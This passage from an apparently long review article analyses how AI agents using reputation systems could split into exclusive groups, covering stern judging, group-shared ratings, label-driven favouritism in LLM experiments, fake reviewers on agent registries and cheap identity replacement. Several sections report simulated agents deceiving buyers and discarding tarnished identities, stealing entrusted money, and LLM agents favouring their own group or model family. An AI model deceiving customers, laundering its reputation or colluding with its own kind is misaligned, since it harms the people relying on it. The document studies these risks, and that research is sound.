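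A newcomer may also learn the rule that a population already uses. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, placed one learning agent among others that applied simple standing or stern judging. Their method lets the agent trace how an act changes its reputation and how that reputation later affects its income. The agent achieved 99% of the reward available under full cooperation. Several standard learning methods instead produced agents that treated everyone the same, regardless of reputation. Such agents would weaken a division between groups if they helped everybody and exploit it if they helped nobody. But reputations in this experiment came from public signals, so the established agents could not disagree about them.

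### What a test for exclusive groups would need

The theory of exclusive groups concerns agents that watch others' dealings, keep their own opinions and make independent mistakes. The table shows how the main experiments compare.

| Experiment | How agents form opinions | Faulty information | Evidence that bears on groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* | Own experience and messages that everyone reads | False messages | Inequality of earnings |
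| Ren and colleagues | Own experience and gossip | None added | Network pictures from one run |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Own reading of a shared record | None added | Payoffs of each model |
| Wu and Silva | Own observation, averaged with others' | None added | Equality of harvests |
| Song and colleagues | Own experience and neighbours' ratings | None added | Differences in learned behaviour |

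None of the five experiments with language models gives observers independent errors at a known rate and then checks, pair by pair, whether agents agree about nearly everyone or nearly nobody. RepuNet comes closest, because its agents keep separate ratings. Wu and Silva's experiment comes closest in how agents observe, since several of them judge the same act and can reach different verdicts. The false messages in ALIGN reach all agents at once, so they resemble a shared error more than a faulty entry in one agent's log.

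The experiments may also be too short for the agents to settle into a single division. Under stern judging without errors, this takes an average of (*N* − 1)² rounds, a result found by tracing the columns of the opinion matrix back to their origins. For 20 agents, that is 361 rounds, or about 18 turns as donor for each agent. The scores in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* imply that each agent had only four such turns. No two agents met twice, so there must have been at least nine agents, and even nine stern judges would need about seven turns each on average.

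A suitable test would still be small by current standards. If all 20 agents judged every act, 361 rounds would require about 7,200 verdicts. Errors would have to be rare but not negligible. With independent mistakes in 1% of verdicts, the earlier calculation for stern judging gives a typical agreement between two observers of 0.76, ignoring sign, compared with 0.22 if each opinion were decided by a coin toss. With mistakes in 5% of verdicts, typical agreement would fall to 0.47, and a split would be harder to recognise.

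The agents would have to start with mixed opinions of one another, since a population that starts out united can take a long time to divide. The researchers would record every agent's rating of every other at regular intervals. They would run the same agents once with stern judging written into their instructions and once with no stated rule, to test whether a model's own way of judging divides a population or keeps it united. Pairs would have to meet at random, because agents that could avoid their enemies would cooperate almost all the time, even in a deeply split population.

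## When groups exist beforehand: separate ratings and labels

Stern judging can split a population that starts with no groups, but many AI agents will belong to groups from the start because they run on the same model, work for the same company or use the same marketplace. If these agents favour their own group, it may be because the groups read different ratings of the same agents, or because they react to a label such as a model's name, rather than because of their judging rule and its errors.

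### One rule, but a separate list for each group

Many earlier explanations of favouritism relied on a double standard, such as a rule that approves of helping members but not outsiders. Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, showed that separate ratings are enough to produce favouritism. They modelled a very large population divided into equal groups. Each group has one observer, which judges every donor in the population and shares its ratings with its own group. All observers apply the same assessment rule to members and outsiders alike. Donors help anyone rated good on their group's list, regardless of which group that recipient belongs to. The only source of error is that each observer independently records the wrong verdict with a small probability μ.

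Favouritism arises because a donor acts on the same list that its group's observer uses to judge it. Under simple standing or stern judging, that observer therefore approves of the donor whether it helps or refuses, and the donor's group rates it good with probability 1 − μ. Other groups judge the same act by their own lists, which contain different mistakes.

Suppose group 2's observer has wrongly marked C as bad, and A, a member of group 1, helps C. Group 1 rates C good, so A keeps its good reputation there. Under stern judging, group 2 marks A as bad for helping a bad agent, and its members start to refuse A. Group 2's observer approves of these refusals, but group 1's observer marks the refusing members as bad. The original error has now given members of each group a bad reputation with the other group, but not with their own.

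Under simple standing, group 2 would have approved of A's help and the mistake would not have spread, so favouritism stays weak. Under stern judging, outsiders end up rated good on each list only half the time. Image scoring produces no favouritism.

The next table shows results from Nakamura and Masuda's equations for ten groups with μ = 1%. If pairing were random, 10% of meetings would take place within a group. The last column gives the values of *b*/*c* at which discriminators resist both free riders and unconditional helpers if errors are very rare.

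| Meetings within a group | Assessment rule | Members rated good | Outsiders rated good | Meetings that end in help | Stable if *b*/*c* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Simple standing | 99% | 94% | 94% | between 1 and 1.1 |
| 10% | Stern judging | 99% | 50% | 55% | above 5.5 |
| 50% | Simple standing | 99% | 97% | 98% | between 1 and 2 |
| 50% | Stern judging | 99% | 50% | 75% | above 1.9 |
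| 80% | Simple standing | 99% | 98% | 99% | between 1 and 5 |
| 80% | Stern judging | 99% | 50% | 89% | above 1.2 |

Under stern judging, the gap between members and outsiders is the same however often the groups meet, but it does less damage when they meet rarely. Agents that deal mostly with their own group lose little from a bad reputation elsewhere, so they resist free riders at a lower *b*/*c*. Their favouritism is also easier to overlook, since 89% of meetings can end in help even when agents refuse to help half of all outsiders.

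Competition between groups may even favour the rule with the larger gap. In simulations where some groups used stern judging and others used simple standing, the stern judging groups earned more when *b* was only twice *c*. When *b* was six times *c*, whichever rule was already common tended to do better.

In a very large population, the groups help half of all outsiders and so are not exclusive. In a small population with rare errors, the multiplication rule for stern judging implies that the two groups' lists agree either about everyone, so that everybody helps everybody, or about nobody, so that the groups are exclusive. One error in *N* still prevails, but it reverses relations between the two groups all at once, because all members of a group share one list. With 100 agents, this would happen after about 100 errors on average, and in the long run the population would spend half of its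 time divided.

Rating platforms for AI agents could have the same effect, although this is an inference from a model of human groups. Suppose two marketplaces each rate all agents, including those registered with the other, and judge every new act by their own earlier ratings. Agents that consult only their own marketplace would come to favour others registered there, even if both marketplaces were impartial and nobody could see where an agent was registered. An audit would show that both marketplaces use the same rule. A log that one company's agents share only among themselves would work the same way.

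### Judging an agent by its group

Agents can also save effort by rating a whole group instead of each member. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) models such stereotypes in a population of two equal groups. An observer forms a stereotype by judging one act by a random member of a group and applying the verdict to the whole group. Agents can share stereotypes with everyone, share them only within their group or keep them private, and they have the same options for ratings of individuals.

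Under stern judging with 2% errors, favouritism appeared when groups kept separate ratings of either individuals or whole groups. It did not appear when all ratings were public or all were private. If each agent judges alone in a very large population, two members of the same group agree no more often than any other pair, so neither has a reason to favour the other.

If everyone is a discriminator, a stereotype shared by the whole population can produce more cooperation than private ratings of individuals. But it gives agents little reason to help, because an observer will rarely sample any particular agent's act, so a free rider benefits from its group's reputation whatever it does. With *b* at three times *c*, discriminators that relied on stereotypes could not keep free riders out, even when all ratings were public.

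Agents may adopt stereotypes anyway if looking up individuals costs enough, and the habit is then hard to break. In one case, Kawakatsu and colleagues calculated that agents would keep using stereotypes about 85% of the time until the cost of a lookup fell to roughly a third of the cost of helping, and would then suddenly stop. An AI agent that checks only the average rating of another agent's provider would be using a stereotype in this sense.

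### What an arbitrary label does

A stereotype is based on observed conduct and can change from good to bad, whereas a label only identifies an agent's group. Henri Tajfel found around 1970 that people favour their own group even when the division is arbitrary. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested whether language models do the same, using 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies.

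A typical society had eight agents in two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider, and the agents involved logged the result. Each agent then made separate decisions in which Chen changed one thing at a time, such as whether the agent could see the labels or its log. Favouritism is the points an agent gave to its own group minus the points it gave to the other group.

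In earlier studies of this kind, agents could not keep any points. Under that condition, the label alone had a large effect on 12 of the OpenAI models, with a median of about 6 points out of 10. The effect fell to about 2 when agents could keep points. The wording of the task without that option contributed to the difference. In that task, more than half of the agents' splits gave everything to one side. This share fell to 25% when Chen deleted only the sentence telling agents that they would receive nothing, and to zero when agents could keep points.

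Once giving had a cost, past conduct mattered more than the label. Access to the log raised favouritism by 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and longer logs raised it further until the effect levelled off. Some of this increase may be direct reciprocity, since the log showed each agent who had been generous to it. But 13 models also favoured strangers with their group's label, who had never given them anything.

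Chen then replaced the real logs with invented ones and hid the two candidates' labels. The table shows favouritism, measured in points, for some models. Negative numbers mean the agent gave more to the outsider.

| Model | Label only, no cost | Label only, with cost | Added by the real log, with cost | Invented log: each group favours itself | Invented log: own group favours the other | Invented log: stingy member, generous outsider |
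|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.0 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 6.4 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

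All 18 models favoured the outsider after reading that their own group had favoured the other side. When everyone in the invented log had shared equally, no model showed more than 1.6 points of favouritism. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they observe and have no fixed preference for their own group.

GPT-6 Astra, for example, split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies in societies with a real history, but took sides after reading an invented log in which others had done so. Its own societies had been fair from the first round, so they contained no favouritism to copy. Claude Opus 5.5 is a partial exception, because it copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

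The last column tests whether an individual's record outweighs its group membership. In the log, two groups favour themselves, but the candidate from the agent's own group had repeatedly given the agent 0 to 2 points, while the outsider had given it 8 to 10. The 11 stronger OpenAI models favoured the outsider, and the four smallest favoured the member. This is encouraging, but it concerns only how the candidates had treated the agent itself. Indirect reciprocity requires that a good record with third parties also outweigh group membership, which this result does not show.

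Chen's further experiments varied what happened after the first ten rounds:

- **A member cheats.** Agents on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models gave the cheat almost nothing but treated the rest of its group much as before. They were therefore slower to condemn a group than the observers of Kawakatsu and colleagues, who need only one bad act.
- **A group turns on one of its own.** Two members mistreated an agent for five rounds and the rest went along with it. On 12 models, the victim then gave far less to uninvolved members too, and mostly kept the points instead of giving them to outsiders. A public reprimand by the rest of the group usually repaired more of the damage than an apology or the return of the points.
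- **Agents may change groups for free.** Agents on eight models accepted none of these offers, and on six others they accepted at most 10%. When Chen's script moved them anyway, agents on 14 models favoured strangers with the new label over strangers with the old one.

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Rewriting the task in plain prose removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini, but the effect persisted under every wording on nine stronger models. After the main comparison of models, Chen had agents build their real logs in the costless version of the game, so labels may have started a pattern while following them was free, and the agents may then have kept to it when it had a cost.

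### Model names, personas and humans

Other studies from 2026 found stronger or more persistent effects of labels. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from three to five families of open-weight models. The agents had to elect a leader or agree on whom to remove. In every round, each agent sent its vote and a short message to two others. Some groups saw no labels, some saw each agent's true model family, and some saw shuffled family names.

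To look for factions, Del Giudice and colleagues examined whose votes the agents later matched. They scored how well the resulting clusters fitted the labels, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect fit. Without labels, the clusters hardly fitted the true model families, with scores of 0.02 to 0.08. With true labels, scores rose to between 0.24 and 0.53 in the elections and between 0.55 and 0.76 in the removal game. The agents also formed factions when the names were shuffled, and these followed the displayed names more closely than the actual models. They divided even when colours replaced the family names.

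The factions hurt performance in the two games, where labelled groups needed 30% more rounds and 55% more generated text on average, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The harm was smaller when the elected leader's answer to a difficult science question counted for the whole group.

Labels also affect which peers a model follows. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), 12 open-weight models answered questions from nine question sets after seeing seven peers agree on a wrong answer. The models followed unlabelled peers 13.3% of the time, peers from their own group 16.7% of the time and peers from another group 7.6% of the time. They were more sceptical of the other group when the labels were arbitrary colours than when they were model families.

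When Soffer and colleagues told the models to reason before answering, the models followed unlabelled peers only 6.7% of the time, and most of the difference between groups disappeared. Reasoning may help less when there is no correct answer to find. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were among the models that favoured their own side in Chen's societies, and access to the log increased their favouritism by 7.2 and 5.7 points respectively, even when giving had a cost.

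AI agents can favour peers like themselves even when the group has no name. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B a personality profile and had them hear from two peers, one with a similar profile and one with a different one. All three models accepted wrong answers more often from the similar peer, even when both peers gave the same answer in separate trials. Removing the profiles brought the bias close to zero. Telling GPT-4o to judge arguments on their logic alone also reduced it, more than the other two instructions tested.

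Agents' bias against outsiders does not seem to extend to humans. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had 64 agents divide points between two others by choosing one of 13 options, with the fair ones in the middle. When one recipient belonged to the agent's own group and the other to another group of agents, the agents favoured their own side. In the version where one side's gain equalled the other's loss, their average choice was 4.2, compared with 6.8 when both recipients belonged to the agent's own group. The bias disappeared when the agents believed that the other group was human. Soffer and colleagues likewise found that models were not significantly more sceptical of a human majority than of an unlabelled one. They suggest that this may be because models are trained to defer to people, or because they already assume that unlabelled peers are human.

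### How much the cost explains

Chen's distinction between favouritism with and without a personal sacrifice accounts for much of this disagreement. The agents of Wang and colleagues could not keep any points, so Chen would predict the label's large effect. The models that Soffer and colleagues and Lei and colleagues tested lost nothing by giving a wrong answer. None of these experiments shows that agents would give up anything of their own to favour their side.

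The elections fit less neatly. No agent lost anything by backing its own faction, but the group as a whole did, and factions formed even though every agent was told to pursue the common goal. The agents also had up to 20 or 30 rounds to build on small initial differences, so observed conduct may have reinforced the labels, as it did in Chen's societies. Nobody has repeated the elections with agents losing something by backing their own faction. The choice of models also matters, because Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ignored the label even when they could have favoured their own group without losing anything, and Chen tested none of the open-weight models that formed factions elsewhere.

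*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested how five models treat other models in seven settings, including a shared queue in which an agent could help another only by giving up places for its own computing jobs. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated their own model family better than others, while Grok 4.3 treated its own family worse. Averaged over the settings, the difference between how a model treated its own family and other families was up to 13 percentage points. This average combines help that required a sacrifice with kind words that required little, so it does not contradict Chen. Model names also carry associations that Blue and Gold lack, and a model may have reasons to trust or distrust its own family.

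Similarity can have a much larger effect when both sides have to choose. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar their partner was, from 0% to 100%, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They switched to full cooperation at 60% to 80% similarity. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%.

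The models' reasoning shows little sign of group loyalty. Most of it concerned the model's own payoff, and as similarity rose, it more often included the argument that a similar partner would probably make the same choice, so cooperating was better. This argument does not apply to Chen's agents or to the donation game, because in both cases the recipient has no choice to make. But in a dilemma where both sides act at once, it could lead agents to cooperate with copies of their own model and defect against others, without any history or judging rule.

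### Tests that separate the causes

Researchers who find a split among AI agents can narrow down its cause by changing one condition at a time. The table shows the result to expect from each test if the split has a single cause. These predictions follow from the models and experiments above, but none of the studies has run all three tests on the same agents.

| Cause of the split | Shuffle the labels | Give all agents one list of ratings | Show all agents the same fair conduct |
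|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own stern judging | Groups stay | Groups disappear | Groups stay while old opinions remain |
| Ratings shared only within groups | Groups stay | Groups disappear | Groups stay while old ratings remain |
| Reaction to labels | Groups follow the new labels | Groups may stay | Groups may stay |
| Copying of observed conduct | Strangers' treatment follows the new labels | Groups may stay | Favouritism fades |

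Agents may still recognise one another when their labels are hidden, although hiding labels seems simpler than shuffling them. In Chen's societies, favouritism survived when the labels were removed but the names remained. It fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models when the candidates also received new names. New names would not be a good test here because they separate agents from their reputations, which would break up groups of stern judges too. Shuffling the labels and keeping the names leaves every reputation intact. In a related design for ratings, the agents in *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) judge one another's answers with or without seeing which model wrote them.

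Repeating the experiment with new random opinions at the start of each run can show whether a split comes from individual judging or from separate platforms. If it comes from the agents' own judging, they will form different groups each time, whereas separate ratings will always divide them by platform. Giving all the agents a common list of ratings would not distinguish the two causes, because it would end the split in either case.

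Showing every agent the same conduct tests whether agents merely copy what they have seen. Stern judges would stay divided, because their view of even a fair act depends on their old opinions of the recipient. This test is especially useful when agents choose their partners, as in RepuNet, since members of a cluster may then know little about anyone outside it.

In all of these tests, agents should have to give up some of their own resources to help. Otherwise, a model that follows a label only when it loses nothing by doing so would look the same as one that would sacrifice resources for its group.

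## Where AI agents differ from the people in the models

The people in most of these models make mistakes independently, keep one identity permanently and take orders from no one. AI agents can differ from them on all three points. The table lists the assumptions that matter most for exclusive groups. The effects in the last column are inferences from the models and from studies of existing agents, because nobody has tested them directly.

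| Assumption in the models | What may differ among AI agents | Likely effect on exclusive groups |
|---|---|---|
| Observers make independent mistakes | Copies of a model share many mistakes | A united population splits more slowly, and a divided one stays divided longer |
| Each agent keeps one identity | Companies can replace or duplicate agents cheaply | Less likely if everyone treats newcomers alike |
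| Observers see both help and refusals | Public records show payments but no refusals, and each service calculates its own scores | More likely, possibly with more than two groups |
| Rules spread because they pay | Developers choose the rules and change them in updates | One update can end a split or make one possible |
| Every opinion is good or bad | Agents keep several scores, or have no opinion at all | Complete splits become rarer and partial ones more common |
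| Donors act on their own opinions | Owners can order agents to help or refuse | More likely along company lines |

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki let every observer err independently, which suits people better than copies of one language model. Under stern judging, independent errors multiply the expected agreement between two observers by (1 − 2*e*)² with each update. If their errors have a correlation *r*, the factor becomes

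(1 − 2*e*)² + 4*e*(1 − *e*)*r*.

If each correct verdict counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1, these numbers have a variance of 4*e*(1 − *e*). The second term arises because the correlation adds *r* times that variance to the average product of the two observers' numbers.

At *e* = 0.05, the factor is 0.81 if errors are independent and 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.9 = 0.981 if *r* = 0.9. The table shows how much difference this makes. Its last column gives the typical long-run agreement between two observers in a population of 100, compared with 0.10 for coin tosses.

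| Correlation of errors | Factor per update | Both observers wrong about the same act | Turns as donor per agent until agreement halves | Typical agreement in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.25% | 4 | 0.23 |
| 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.6% | 5 | 0.26 |
| 0.56 | 0.92 | 2.9% | 8 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.981 | 4.5% | 36 | 0.59 |

Hossain and colleagues formed 68 panels from their judges, and the panels' average correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.28. Their three frontier models reached 0.56 on one dataset. The value of 0.9 is a guess for exact copies that read the same text.

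Copies that start out united should therefore take about ten times as long to split into groups as independent observers would. Shared errors also help existing groups survive, so they slow change in either direction and make a population's starting point matter more.

Shared errors also concentrate the harm on fewer agents. At *r* = 0.9, if one observer wrongly marks a donor bad, any other observer has about a 90% chance of having made the same mistake. Agents are misjudged no more often than with independent errors, but a misjudged agent loses nearly everyone's help at once, as it would if a public body had made the mistake. Even different models can share errors. All nine judges that Kohli tested were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

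In a mixed population, agreement should last longer between agents of the same model family. *SynthAVE* reports correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. With these correlations and *e* = 0.05, a population of stern judges that starts out united would have an expected agreement of 0.41 within families and 0.29 between them after each agent has been the donor ten times. Both figures would then keep falling towards zero, so errors of this kind alone would not produce a lasting division between model families.

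A lasting preference for one's own model family could split cooperation among AI agents into exclusive groups. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four older families of open-weight models judge one another's answers. Judges supported their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did, although no judge saw its own answers. Much of this effect seems to come from familiarity, because it shrank by 61% when Awuni and colleagues accounted for how predictable each judge found the text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a similar preference in rankings of medical answers, where judges placed their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher than other judges did.

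Such a bias would affect stern judges differently from random errors. Once opinions have settled into two groups, a stern judge can mistakenly rate a member of its own family good only if that agent is in the opposite group. If the error prevails, the judge moves to that agent's group. Errors of this kind would therefore gather a family in one group, whereas random errors scatter it over both. Two families might still end up in the same group, unless judges also rated outsiders too harshly.

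This argument assumes that a preference for familiar text when judging answers carries over to judging who helped whom, which nobody has shown. A plain log entry contains no text by the donor that could seem familiar. Hiding model names, which prevented factions in the experiments of Del Giudice and colleagues, would not remove a preference for familiar text. There is also some evidence against strong divisions between model families. Soffer and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in conformity towards a majority from the model's own family, and the models that Kundu and colleagues tested tended to judge other models' reasoning as very similar to their own.

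### Cheap identities and fake reviewers

A person who loses their good reputation usually has to live with it, but an AI agent's owner may be able to register the agent under a new identity. Much of the evidence comes from ERC-8004, a protocol that lets anyone register AI agents and publish feedback about them on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and feedback record on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May.

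| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback without proof of payment or a linked task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
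| Median cost of lifting an average score above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registered identities are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% never received a link to a file describing the agent. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 registered identities in blockchain markets by October 2026, but the earlier figures suggest that far fewer agents were at work behind them.

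The protocol forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from a new account. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. Shared funding does not prove fraud, since a platform that opens accounts for its users would produce the same pattern. In the largest clusters, however, reviewers also rated one agent after another with the same scores and tags, which looks automated.

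Fake reviewers can mislead only agents that use other agents' ratings. This gives designers a reason to return to private assessment, where each agent relies on its own log.

Replacing an identity is a different problem. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that attracts more business as its reputation grows. In each period, the agent can either work honestly for a fee or steal part of the money entrusted to it and start again with a poor reputation.

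Suppose customers entrust the agent with 100 per period, and it earns 5% of this in fees but could steal half. After a theft, its new identity attracts only 10 per period. The agent values each period at 95% of the one before. In the simplest version of the model, where reputations barely change between thefts, honest work is worth 100 in total, while stealing now and in every later period is worth 145 if new identities are free. Honesty becomes the better choice once each new identity costs more than 2.25. If the agent has no better use for the deposit, requiring it to deposit 20% of the entrusted money and forfeit this after a theft would also be enough, because it reduces the value of stealing to 87.

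In this model, a better reputation does not always make an agent more trustworthy, because it increases both the agent's future fees and the amount it can steal. If the agent can steal a larger share of the money entrusted to it than the fee rate divided by one minus the discount factor, the temptation to steal grows with reputation. With a fee of 2% and the same discounting, that limit is 40%.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with 12 buyers and 12 sellers, in which some of the sellers were identities of a single deceptive agent. This agent sold poor cars as good ones and replaced any identity whose reputation fell below 0.3 with a new one that started at 0.8. It received less than 5% of revenue when it controlled three sellers, and 10% to 17% when it controlled nine. Buyers also became more cautious, and bids fell from about ten per round to six. Honest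 sellers kept nearly perfect reputations while the deceptive identities' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers didn't use the difference consistently.

### How newcomers could reunite a divided population

The ability to change identity easily helps free riders, but under stern judging it could also reunite exclusive groups. Suppose that a population has split into two groups and one agent returns under a new name that everyone, including the agent itself, rates good. The column of opinions about this agent is now unanimous. Agents that help it earn everyone's approval, so their columns become unanimous too. Like a new division after an error, this unanimous column has a probability of 1/*N* of replacing all the others. If it does, all agents end up helping each other.

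In a population of 100, ending the split would take about 100 replacements on average. The same number of errors moves only about one agent to the other side. If replacements are as common as errors, and both are rare enough for opinions to settle after each one, the population should be close to united most of the time. Without replacements, it would almost never be close to united.

All of this requires everyone to rate newcomers alike, but that rating need not be good. If newcomers start with a good reputation, a free rider can change its name after every refusal and always receive help. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 5, this is worthwhile if a new name costs less than 5. If everyone rates newcomers bad instead, they still agree, and a new name is worth nothing to a free rider until it earns a good reputation under that name. An honest newcomer gets no help until its first turn as donor, so it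 loses *b* once on average. The newcomer must also rate itself bad at first, or the others may unite in a group that excludes it.

In the models, errors change the size of a group by one agent at a time, but a company could add a hundred copies of an AI agent overnight. Each copy would have the original's log, and therefore the same friends and enemies. The copies would strengthen the original's group unless other agents judged them as newcomers.

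### Pooled ratings in a divided population

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues built Cairn, a service where agents look up a tool, website or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards (*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, 2026). Scores run from 0 to 1 and start at 0.5. Ratings lose half their weight every three days. A score based on few ratings stays close to 0.5, so one worst-possible rating lowers a new agent's score only to 0.458.

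Chard and colleagues tested this scoring method in simulations with dishonest agents. Slanderers gave all others the lowest rating. Colluders served only members of their own clique and gave one another top ratings and everyone else zero. Persistent liars always gave wrong answers but rated others truthfully.

The method detected colluders under random pairings as long as they were a minority. Slanderers did little damage when they were few, but as their number approached that of the honest agents, nearly all honest agents came to look untrustworthy. The change was sudden because the score is essentially an average, which is reliable only if most of the ratings in it are honest.

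Honest stern judges in the smaller of two exclusive groups behave exactly like these colluders. A pooled score would make the smaller group look like colluders, even though the larger group behaves the same way. If everyone acted on the pooled score, members of the smaller group could recover their reputations by helping the larger group. If everyone kept acting on their own logs, the smaller group would stay excluded and would also have a public record against it.

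Refusing to deal with badly rated agents also makes it harder to learn what they are like. Chard and colleagues measured how well agents detected liars on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed liars and false alarms. Detection was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they preferred partners with high scores. It fell to 0.07 when they excluded everyone below a threshold, because nobody dealt with suspected liars often enough to confirm the suspicion. An agent with an undeserved bad rating would likewise have few chances to correct it.

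Such agents benefit when old ratings fade. Under Cairn's formula, ten of the worst possible ratings in a row reduce a score to 0.18, but it recovers to 0.44 after nine days without new ratings. This could weaken exclusive groups if only an agent's own customers rate it, since outsiders' old complaints would fade. It would not help if bystanders also rated what they saw, because members of the opposing group would give the agent a new bad rating each time they saw it act.

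### Public records and private scores

People see only a small part of what others do. AI agents could in principle see much more, because a shared log can record every transaction. The largest public record so far is of payments through x402, a protocol that lets software agents pay for online services. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) collected 66 million such payments over 157 days, worth $6.1 million in total.

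Users can read the same public record and still form different opinions of an agent. ERC-8004 stores feedback but no official score, so each user decides whose feedback to count and how to combine it. Under the tag "review", some reviewers score from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, so a 4 can be excellent or terrible. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the scores that the same agents received on different blockchains. Cairn's scores had almost no correlation with the points that 5,000 agents had received from other users on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent that is popular on one service may therefore look untrustworthy on another.

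Defences against fake reviewers can deliberately make assessment private. Anduin, for example, gives each buyer its own ratings. If buyer A pays provider P, and buyer B pays both P and Q, then Q receives a rating from A's point of view because A and B both use P. Even a thousand fake buyers cannot raise this rating until they spend real money at a provider that A uses. In the version that predicted buyers' choices best, manipulation cost about 20% of what the buyer had spent, compared with 0.9% for a standard method based on similar buyers.

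The drawback is that providers without such a connection have no rating. If two sets of buyers use entirely different providers, each set sees ratings only for its own. The buyers aren't hostile to each other, but if agents deal only with rated providers, trade divides as it would between exclusive groups. This split is much easier to end than one caused by stern judging, because one buyer that pays a provider on each side is enough to connect them.

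Payment records also leave out refusals. Suppose observers use stern judging but learn only about acts of help. They then give each donor the opinion they hold of the recipient it helped, and keep their old opinion of a donor that refuses. Opinions then stop changing only when every agent helps either nobody or everyone in its own group and no one else. There can be any number of groups, because nobody earns approval by refusing a common enemy. Some members may accept help without ever giving any, because nobody sees them refuse. This argument does not determine how many groups would form from a random start. If the records included requests as well as payments, observers could see refusals.

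Zhang and colleagues' proposed system, AgentValve, comes closer to judging agents by their associates. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these links can cover it. Say A trusts B up to 10, B trusts C up to 10, and A pays C 4 through B. If A then complains about C, both limits fall to 6. This puts a firm limit on what A can lose to fake identities, but B also loses some of A's trust for vouching for C. Repeated complaints could cut off honest agents that vouch for unpopular ones, much as stern judges turn against those who help their enemies.

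### Rules that developers choose

In many of the models, individuals copy the rules of those who earn more. Developers can instead give a million agents the same rule in one update, whether or not it has been successful anywhere. Murase and Hilbe proved that no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent, but a company can keep its agents on such a rule for as long as it tolerates the losses.

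The choice of model matters as well as the written rule. Karten and colleagues simulated a market in which five firms, all run by the same model, set prices for the same product. With identical instructions and costs, 87% of firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, compared with 67% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This was a pricing task, but it shows how much changing the model can alter the behaviour of a whole population. Instructions also had an effect in the used-car market, where telling Gemini buyers to check listings more sceptically reduced the deceptive agent's share of revenue by about 30%.

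An update could end a split within a few rounds. Suppose two equal groups of stern judges all switch to simple standing but keep their logs. Simple standing approves of any help, so donors that help a member of their own group now earn a good reputation with the other group too. If the agents see every act and judge it correctly, they all end up helping one another.

An update in the opposite direction, from simple standing to stern judging, would have no immediate effect. A united population would stay united until errors began to divide it, so a developer that tested the new rule only briefly would see nothing wrong.

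Companies are unlikely to update their agents' judging rules at the same time. Le and colleagues found that a second group of stern judges disappeared only when almost every agent used L4, so one company's switch to a more lenient rule may not eliminate such a group. If a company keeps changing its rule, other agents may misread its agents' refusals, since a refusal that was justified under last month's rule may not be justified under the current one.

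### Several scores and no opinion

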